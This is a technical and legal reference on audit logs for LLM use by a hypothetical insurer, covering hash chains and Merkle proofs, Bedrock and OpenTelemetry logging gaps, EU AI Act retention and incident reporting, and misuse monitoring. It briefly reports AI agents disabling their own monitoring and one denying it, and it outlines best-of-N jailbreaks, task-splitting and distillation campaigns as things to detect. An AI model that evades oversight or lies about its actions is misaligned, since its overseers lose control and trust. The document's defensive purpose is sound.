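A configuration version is useful only if someone can look up the settings it refers to. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording configuration changes and approvals in the same log as technical events. In one of their scenarios, a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its assistant needs to know which prompt and settings were live and who approved them. They write that in many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads.

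If a developer at the insurer edited the system prompt on 20 September, the log should record the old version, the new one and the name of the person who approved the change. Lower valuations from 21 September would then be a good reason to test the new prompt, but they wouldn't prove that it was the cause. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but doesn't establish causation.

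A log may not show which safety filter produced a result. Bedrock customers can set up filters called guardrails, and an organisation can impose others on all its accounts. When several guardrails check the same text, CloudTrail's event contains one result for each, in no guaranteed order. AWS warns that nothing in the event links a result to a particular guardrail. The insurer could tell that a filter blocked an email address, but not whether the filter was its own or the parent company's. It would need the guardrail's separate trace to find out, if one is available.

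### What OpenTelemetry leaves out

The insurer should use OpenTelemetry's names where they fit, because many monitoring tools support them. But a program can follow the conventions and never record which model answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from April 2026, requires the name of the requested model when it is available but only recommends recording the name of the model that answered. (A span is the record of one step in a trace.) If a program fills in "gen_ai.response.model", the value should be the exact name of the model used, but the program can only copy what the provider reported.

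Even the provider field can be wrong, as OpenTelemetry warns, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. A call to a relay could be recorded under "openai", so the insurer should also log the address it called.

A span also has only one field for the serving model, so it can't record both models when a fallback model finishes a letter that another model started.

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and answers unless someone opts in, because they are likely to contain personal data. That is a sensible default, but a company that relies on traces alone may discover during a complaint that it has no copy of what the model wrote.

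The field names are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry says existing software that uses version 1.36.0 or earlier of the conventions should keep reporting the old names by default. Two of the insurer's applications could therefore use different names for the same thing, such as "gen_ai.system" and its replacement, "gen_ai.provider.name". A search for only one name would miss the other application's traffic without returning an error. The simplest fix is for the gateway to translate everything into the insurer's own schema and record the version it translated from.

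### Gaps that exist by default

A company can also lose records because it never turned a log on. Bedrock's two endpoints have different defaults:

| | bedrock-runtime (older) | bedrock-mantle (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Call log in CloudTrail | On | Off, and costs extra |
| Content log | Off | Not available |
| Event source | bedrock.amazonaws.com | bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com |
| Names of inference events | "InvokeModel", "Converse" and their streaming versions | "CreateInference" |

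If the insurer moves one of its models to the newer endpoint in September, the AWS logs available to it will contain neither the calls nor the letters unless someone changes the settings. Even if an administrator turns on the call log, the insurer's saved searches will still look for the older event source and miss those calls. A weekly report would then show a drop in traffic, and an alert for calls from unfamiliar network addresses would not go off. Every search and alert therefore has to cover both event sources.

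The content log on the older endpoint also has gaps. An administrator must turn it on separately in each account and region, so a gateway that calls Bedrock from Frankfurt and Stockholm needs it on in both. The administrator also chooses which kinds of data to log, and the photographs will be missing if images aren't included. Bedrock puts text of up to 100 KB in the log entry itself and stores larger items as separate files in S3, AWS's file storage service. If the insurer sends the log only to CloudWatch, AWS's searchable log service, and sets up no S3 location, a 2 MB photograph probably won't be there.

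Some gaps in the log are temporary, because CloudTrail can deliver an event late or send a correction, with an "addendum" field that gives the reason. The insurer should therefore wait a day or two before treating a missing event as evidence of a problem.

### Making later changes visible

The insurer needs to protect its own log from its staff, because the car-hire firm will ask whether anyone edited it after the complaint. The usual starting point is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. This prevents accidents and most tampering, but the firm would have to trust the people who run the storage. Hashes let the firm check for itself whether the entries have been changed.

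A SHA-256 hash is always 32 bytes long. Changing one character of an entry gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct another entry with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i − 1) ‖ i ‖ entry(i) ),

where i is the entry's number and ‖ means joining the pieces together. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, builds its audit log this way. A checking program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

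If an administrator changes the serving model recorded in entry 500,000 of a day's log from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the entry's hash will no longer match the value stored in entry 500,001, and the check will fail there. But an administrator who can write to the whole log can recalculate the later hashes in seconds, and every check will then pass.

Cutting entries off the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, points out that the opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone deletes the last 1,000 entries, the result looks exactly like a complete log of fewer events. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated it, but this is true only if the auditor got the latest hash and the number of entries from somewhere the administrator can't reach.

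A plain chain is also awkward for proving a single entry. To show the car-hire firm that one entry belongs to the chain, the insurer would have to hand over every entry after it, including those of the other 39 firms. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify one for the public logs that record website security certificates:

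leaf = HASH( 0x00 ‖ entry )

parent = HASH( 0x01 ‖ left ‖ right )

The program hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of those, until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the tree. The program starts the input with one byte when it hashes an entry and a different byte when it hashes a pair, so no one can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

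In a log with four entries, the leaf hashes are a, b, c and d. The parent of a and b is g, the parent of c and d is h, and the root is the hash of g and h. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the insurer gives the firm that entry plus c and g, without showing it the other three entries. The firm hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d to get h, and combines g and h to get the root. If the result equals the root the insurer published earlier, the entry was in the log when that root was published.

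Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a tree with n entries needs at most

⌈log₂ n⌉

hashes in a proof. With 1,000,000 entries, that is 20, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes up 640 bytes. If the insurer put a whole year's 365 million entries into one tree, the proof would grow to only 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) gives a figure of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events in an older design by Crosby and Wallach, so size isn't an obstacle on either estimate.

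The same tree can prove that a later version of the log still contains all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues state that this consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where n is the number of entries in the later version. If the insurer logs 1,000,000 entries on Monday and another 1,000,000 on Tuesday, it can prove with at most 22 hashes that it didn't change Monday's entries when it added Tuesday's.

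All this depends on someone outside the insurer holding a copy of the root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the same organisation doesn't by itself remove the need to trust that organisation. It proposes a blockchain and mentions timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives. The insurer probably doesn't need a blockchain. It could send the root and the entry count every hour to an outside timestamping service and to all 40 firms, some of which would presumably keep them.

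If the insurer published a root every hour, somebody could still rewrite the entries since the last root, about 42,000 at the average rate. The insurer could also send different roots to different firms. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in certificate logs. Recipients can guard against it by comparing the roots they received.

Personal data can be deleted without changing the log if the data is stored outside it. *aiAuthZ* puts a hash of the content in the chain and keeps the encrypted content separately. When the retention period ends, it erases the content and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still passes its checks. The insurer could delete a photograph in the same way and still prove when it processed the claim. How long it must keep each record is a legal question.

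### A working chain in CloudTrail

The insurer can use CloudTrail's built-in hash chain for the AWS part of its records. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, AWS produces a digest file every hour with the hashes of the log files it delivered. Each digest also contains the previous digest's hash and signature, and AWS signs it with a private key. The insurer's administrators don't have that key, so they can't change a file and then rebuild a valid chain.

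This protection is on by default when a customer creates a trail (a continuing copy of the log) in AWS's web console. On the command line, the customer has to enable it, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. Enabling it only produces the digests, so someone at the insurer still has to run the check. The check works backwards from the newest digest and, according to AWS, reports any period it can't validate.

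A break in the chain can have an innocent cause. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes how a misconfigured storage bucket can block some digests, which AWS then tries to deliver again. If somebody turns validation off for a week, however, AWS creates no digests for the log files it delivers that week, and the next digest has blank fields where the details of the previous one should be. An investigator would want to know who turned validation off.

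AWS also delivers a digest for hours with no activity, so the customer can show that no log files arrived. That doesn't show that nobody called a model. If the trail leaves out calls to bedrock-mantle, an hour with only such calls would presumably also produce an empty digest with a valid signature.

### Entries that were never written

Hashes and signatures protect an entry only after someone has written it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that if a company leaves an action out of its log, neither the signed entries nor the published checkpoint changes, so both still pass every check. False entries also pass. If the gateway copied the requested model's name into the field for the serving model, the Merkle tree would preserve the mistake.

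Although no number of valid records can show that an agent never did something it had no permission to do, a single authentic record can be enough to show that it did, as long as the list of permissions is complete.

A selection of genuine entries can also be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) makes this point about searches, where every result may be valid but others may be missing. If the insurer gives the car-hire firm 225,000 entries with a proof for each, the firm can't tell from the proofs whether there should have been ten more. This is why each firm's entries have their own numbering. If the insurer publishes the firm's latest number along with the root, the firm can check for gaps.

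The insurer has to decide which events should produce a log entry before anyone can tell that one is missing. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that an existing standard for signing log messages can reveal messages lost in transit but doesn't specify which steps must generate a message. For the claims assistant, the insurer might require one entry when an attempt starts, another when it ends, and a request ID on every letter in the claims system.

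The start entry should come before the attempt. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that withholds permission for an agent's action until it has safely stored a record of the decision. The insurer's gateway could likewise write the start entry, wait for the storage to confirm it, and only then send the request to a provider. If the gateway then crashes, an investigator can see a start entry without an end entry. LiteLLM writes its logs after returning the answer, so a crash could leave no record of the request.

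The drawback is that the assistant stops working whenever the log fails. The extra delay should hardly matter for an answer that takes several seconds, but a log failure after a hailstorm would be a serious problem. The insurer could reduce the risk with a second log store in another location. For the tool that helps employees find documents, it may be better to let requests through when the log is down and accept some gaps in the record.

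The systems being logged should also have no control over the software that writes the log. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had found agents weakening the systems that monitored them, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so.

The claims assistant and its agents should therefore have no credentials for the log store, and the gateway should be able to add entries but not change them. The people who run the gateway shouldn't also administer the log or be able to turn off the providers' logs. Anyone who can delete Bedrock's content-logging configuration can stop the content log without altering or deleting any entries. Stopping CloudTrail is easier to notice because AWS delivers a final digest, which can cover the event that stopped it.

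### How much storage this needs

AWS's sample CloudTrail record for an inference call is about 1.2 KB. The insurer's entries have more fields, so 2 KB is a reasonable allowance for the start and end entries together. The other sizes below are assumptions: 10 KB of text per request (roughly 2,500 tokens) and one 2 MB photograph for every four requests.

| Record | Size | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
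| Gateway's call log | 2 KB per request | 2 GB | 0.7 TB |
| Copies of providers' call logs | 2 KB per request | 2 GB | 0.7 TB |
| Traces | 3 KB per request | 3 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Prompts and answers | 10 KB per request | 10 GB | 3.7 TB |
| Photographs | 2 MB each, 250,000 a day | 500 GB | 182.5 TB |
| Merkle tree | 64 bytes per request | 0.06 GB | 0.02 TB |

The total is about 517 GB a day, and photographs account for 97% of it. Everything else comes to about 6 TB a year before compression, so the insurer has no good financial reason to keep only a sample of its call log or traces.

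The insurer can also avoid most of the storage space that photographs would take up. One upload may set off four requests, and a content log that saved the picture each time would grow by 2 TB a day. The insurer should store each photograph once and put its hash and location in the log. If the claims system already keeps the original, the log might not need a copy. But the gateway may shrink or convert a picture before sending it, and the hash has to match the version the model received.

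### Testing for missing entries

To find out whether its log is complete, the insurer has to compare it with records that the gateway didn't write. The provider's bill is a good place to start, because the provider has a financial reason to count every call it can charge for.

Suppose the gateway sends 600,000 requests to Bedrock on 24 September, averaging 2,000 input tokens each, so its log totals 1.2 billion tokens. If the bill shows 1.23 billion, the 30 million difference is equivalent to 15,000 missing requests. The cause could be harmless, such as charges for declined attempts that the logging code left out, but the insurer should find it.

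The log can closely match the bill and still be missing entries. If the totals agree to within 0.1%, 600 requests could still be missing. The comparison also won't reveal a missing entry for a refusal that the provider didn't charge for. Duplicates can offset missing entries in the total, for example if the insurer counts both of CloudTrail's events for a streamed answer.

Matching individual IDs is more reliable. For the same day, the comparison with CloudTrail might look like this:

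| Result | Attempts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| In both logs | 599,760 | Whether the model names and token counts agree |
| Only in the gateway's log | 240 | Failed connections, late CloudTrail events, or an endpoint the trail doesn't cover |
| Only in CloudTrail, with a developer's credential | 1,200 | Why the developer's program bypasses the gateway |
| Only in CloudTrail, with the gateway's credential | 90 | Lost log entries or a stolen credential |

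The gateway counted 600,000 attempts and AWS counted 601,050. Comparing the totals would show a difference of only 1,050, but comparing the IDs shows that 1,530 attempts appear in just one log. The 90 in the last row are the most worrying, and the insurer should treat them as possible theft until it can explain them.

If both the gateway and the provider missed a call, this comparison would miss it too. The claims system offers another check, because it contains the letters that clients received. The insurer can choose 300 letters at random and look for the log entries behind each one. If 1% of all letters had no entry, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be

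0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If all 300 letters have entries, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters lack one. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000.

Finally, the insurer should send a test request with a known ID through every combination of model, cloud and endpoint each day, and check two days later that the ID appears in every log that should contain it. There are only a few combinations, so this costs almost nothing. The test would have revealed the missing bedrock-mantle records within days of the switch, early enough for the insurer to turn the log on before most of the disputed letters went out.

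## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and reported

The insurer designed its logs to answer complaints, and the law probably requires much less logging for the claims assistant. The EU's AI Act applies its logging rules only to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly through lists of products and uses. The entry for insurance covers systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Valuing a dented door isn't on the lists, so the claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, although data protection law still applies to it.

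Suppose the insurer is also building a pricing tool that uses Claude to suggest health-insurance premiums for individuals. That tool would be high-risk, and the insurer would have to log its operation, keep the logs and report serious incidents.

### When the rules apply

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including the pricing tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

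A system that is already on the market or in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the insurer launches the pricing tool in mid-2027 and doesn't change it, it could avoid the logging rules for a while. But the model's provider will eventually withdraw the snapshot, and the insurer will have to replace the model. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether that is a significant design change, but it would be hard to argue that it isn't when the tool's output comes almost entirely from the model. An insurer that relies on the exemption therefore needs a record of every model change to show that it still qualifies.

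The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73, on serious incidents, is in another chapter and has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 presumably has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

### Whether the log must name the model

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release.

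artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which include software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, mistakenly gives nearly the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems, including those, such as an insurer's pricing tool, that have no reference database to record.

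Article 12 doesn't mention the model, so the law doesn't expressly require the insurer to record which model served each request, but the insurer will probably have to do so anyway. If it tested and documented the pricing tool with Claude Fable 5, and a gateway rule sends some requests to an untested model, that could be a substantial modification. The log is supposed to help identify such modifications, but it wouldn't reveal this one unless it recorded the serving model. If the tool uses one pinned model with no router or fallback, the insurer could arguably comply by recording each deployment instead.

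*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log with inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, but the advice is sensible. For example, an insurer should be able to find out if an underwriter approved 400 suggested premiums in an hour, which the model's name would not show.

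### Who owes what when the model belongs to someone else

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. (Elsewhere in this reference, "provider" means the company that serves the model.) A deployer uses an AI system professionally. The insurer is both the provider and a deployer of the pricing tool, although Anthropic made the model. Another insurer that licensed the tool would also be a deployer.

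| Party | Main duties for the pricing tool |
|---|---|
| The insurer, as provider | Build in the logging, keep the logs it controls and report serious incidents |
| The insurer, as deployer | Monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls |
| Another insurer that licenses the tool | The same duties as a deployer, and tell the provider immediately about a serious incident |
| Anthropic, as the supplier of the model | Agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the provider |

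Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the insurer also has to check the periods in that law. CloudTrail's default 90-day history is too short if the insurer relies on it for part of the log.

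The duty covers only logs under the company's control. The insurer doesn't control Anthropic's internal record of why a classifier declined a request, so it needs a contract to get it. The Omnibus helps by adding AI models to the list of supplies in Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It also made breaches punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't list the agreement's contents in detail, so the insurer should ask for every response to name the serving model, for notice before a snapshot is withdrawn, and for help in tracing a disputed request.

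If the insurer turns a finished general-purpose assistant into a pricing tool, the insurer becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original provider does not have to supply any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The insurer should check for such a clause before it starts work, because it could otherwise take on all of a provider's duties without most of the information it needs to fulfil them.

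### The unfinished standards

Companies that follow a European standard can be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The EU had cited no logging standard by the summer of 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described two drafts. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of logging and had reached its final draft. The European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international standard and connects it to the Act, and had just gone out for comment.

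CEN plans to publish *prEN 18229-1*, the European draft, on 30 May 2027 and *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international standard, on 14 June 2027. If both dates hold, the insurer will have about six months with the published standards before the law applies. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to save time, which lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well.

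EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act, covers quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following the standard would not settle what the pricing tool's log should contain.

The drafts are worth reading now because they come closer than Article 12 to requiring a record of which model served each request. The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's operation from its logs to verify that it matched "the version placed on the market". An insurer can hardly do that for a request if it doesn't know which model answered. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that the international draft calls for component identifiers and, when something fails, a record of retries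 and fallbacks. That draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so the insurer could keep its own schema.

Under the European draft, if the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the logs must also last long enough for somebody to identify the harm and trace its source. Suppose the pricing tool quotes a customer far too high a premium, and the customer goes without cover and falls ill a year later. Logs kept only for the six-month legal minimum would be gone by then, so the insurer should plan to keep them longer.

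### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A pricing tool that illegally charged disabled customers more might qualify, but an ordinary valuation error wouldn't.

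The provider reports to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. For an insurer this is usually its financial supervisor. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these limits:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
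- ten days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The 15 days can run from the moment a deployer becomes aware, so a licensee that waits two weeks to mention a problem could leave the insurer one day to report it. The contract should require notice within hours. The first report may be incomplete, which matters because matching records from several clouds could take longer than two days. Until it has informed the authority, the provider must not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. If the insurer calls the model through an alias, the model's owner could replace the model during that time without the insurer changing anything.

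Financial firms have a narrower reporting duty under the AI Act because they already report major IT incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the Commission's draft of September 2025, these firms must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. So a day-long failure of the pricing tool might need a report only under DORA, while discriminatory premiums could need one under the AI Act.

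In the claims assistant example, a shorter deadline may apply under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the stray claim number in the car-hire firm's letter could identify a person, the insurer may have disclosed personal data to the wrong company. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the insurer only processes the data on a client's behalf, it must tell that client without undue delay. In either case, the insurer can't wait for a full investigation to finish.

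### What frontier developers must report

Companies that develop the most capable models have separate duties, which don't pass to their customers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table shows SB 53 as signed in September 2025 and the RAISE Act in the version agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.

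| Rules | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
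| SB 53, imminent danger | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that it happened |

The triggers for reporting differ more than the deadlines. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the critical safety incidents it defines mostly involve injury, death or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found an agent that had weakened its monitoring and then denied it. The deception alone would not have made that case reportable in California.

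The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, so a near miss may not count. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission can ask questions without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

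Signatories of the EU code also agree to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. None of these rules requires developers to tell the insurer when an incident affects the model it uses, so the insurer should ask for such notice in its contract.

### Data protection law and the duty to delete

The GDPR prohibits organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. It doesn't set a fixed period, so the insurer has to choose one for each purpose and be able to justify it. The possibility that the data might be useful later isn't a justification. The Omnibus confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act.

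The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because Article 12 requires a record of events but not a copy of every prompt. The insurer can keep a call log with random identifiers for years and delete the photographs and letters much sooner. The identifiers are still personal data as long as somebody holds the table that links them to people, so the call log needs a deletion date too.

People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The insurer may refuse where EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or where it needs the data for a legal claim. The car-hire firm's complaint would justify keeping the disputed letters and the records behind them, but not suspending deletion for the other 39 firms unless their records were needed to explain the stray claim number.

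Authorities can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. The Omnibus gives the AI Office this power over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, so an order could cover ChatGPT but not the insurer's pricing tool. The best-known preservation order so far came from a US court.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that conversations users had deleted might contain evidence, such as ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June.

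The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and the ordinary API. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers with zero data retention. An insurer that used the ordinary API that summer had a contract under which OpenAI normally deleted content after 30 days, but OpenAI kept the content.

On 9 October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the order and released OpenAI from preserving new conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion periods, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. A letter drafted through the ordinary API in June 2025 could therefore still have been stored after its deletion date had passed and the order had ended. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, the court required OpenAI to hand over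 20 million de-identified conversations.

A European customer can't easily reconcile an order like this with the GDPR. A legal obligation justifies keeping personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a company facing an American order needs another justification, such as a legitimate interest in defending itself. The insurer can't resolve this conflict for OpenAI, but it can send less personal data, use zero data retention where the model allows it, and tell its clients that a court may override a provider's deletion period.

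### The insurer's retention schedule

The schedule below combines the duties that apply to the insurer. Where the law gives no minimum, the insurer has to set a period and write down why.

| Duty | Record that satisfies it | Minimum period | Deletion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs, for the pricing tool from 2 December 2027 | Call log with the serving model, configuration version and any human decision | Six months, or longer if the tool's purpose or financial services law requires it | Delete once the period the insurer has justified is over |
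| AI Act technical documentation, for the pricing tool | Description of the system, its tests and every approved model and fallback | Ten years after the tool goes on the market or into use | Leave personal data out, so that the file can stay whole |
| Serious-incident report | The report, the affected log entries and the exact configuration | None stated in Article 73 | Keep until the authority has closed the case and any claims have expired |
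| GDPR record of a data breach | What happened, its effects and what the insurer did about it | None stated | Keep while the authority may still ask to check it, with as little personal data as possible |
| GDPR storage limit, for both tools | A written period for each type of record, and log entries that show each erasure | None, because the law limits how long the insurer may keep data | Delete photographs, prompts and letters once the claim and any likely dispute are over |
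| Complaint, lawsuit or preservation order | A frozen copy of the relevant letters, photographs and log entries | Until the dispute or the order ends | Suspend deletion for those records only, then resume it |

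## Monitoring for misuse, and how much content to keep for it

The insurer's retention schedule covers only its own records. The companies that run the models may keep their own copies of the same photographs and letters to catch people who use the models to commit crimes. In 2026, these companies and their customers argued over whether catching misuse requires keeping copies, and who should hold them.

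### What a single request can show

A safety classifier that checks each request separately can stop someone who asks outright for working malware. It doesn't have to store the requests, so it can be used with zero data retention. It works badly when no single request is harmful, or when an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

An attacker can split a task into harmless-looking parts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security team might ask either question for legitimate reasons. AI agents can also divide up the work themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining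 your data*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Another method is to reword a blocked request until a version gets through. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. If each variation has a probability p of getting past the classifier, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

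1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a classifier stops 99.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because similar prompts tend to fail together. A monitor that counted refusals for each user would flag the attacker long before the 500th attempt.

The largest published cases involve many accounts. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed three campaigns to Chinese developers. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

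| Developer, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account. One of the insurer's client firms sends more than that in an hour, so a limit on each account's volume would have caught little of the extraction. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with other customers' ordinary ones. Anthropic identified the campaigns partly from network addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

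A provider can find much of that evidence without keeping anyone's prompts. The amount of content a monitor needs depends on what it is looking for:

| Pattern | What gives it away | The least a monitor has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a blocked request | A run of refusals for one user | The number of refusals per user |
| Use of a stolen key | Traffic unlike the owner's | Call logs |
| Extraction through many accounts | Links between accounts, and similar prompts | Account records and call logs, plus some text |
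| A task split into parts | The meaning of several requests together | The text, or a summary of it |
| An agent exceeding its instructions | The sequence of its actions | The instructions and the actions |

The misuse in the first two rows is also harder to spot when a customer sends no safety identifiers, because spotting it depends on telling users apart. The last two rows give the best reasons for keeping content.

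Analysing requests together can also produce new false alarms. The claims assistant sends a million requests a day on one narrow subject, most with the same opening text, so by those measures it resembles a distillation campaign. To avoid a false alarm, the provider would have to recognise the insurer as a business with a plausible reason for the traffic.

### From a 30-day rule to a public beta

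On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models. The June version of its policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform. The rule changed nothing for customers who didn't have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the rule applies to, which by November were Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models.

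Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Many customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still couldn't easily use the models, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Adding another company that stores their data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts, which the insurer would have had to do with 40 firms.

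OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies hold the required copies themselves, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026). Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready.

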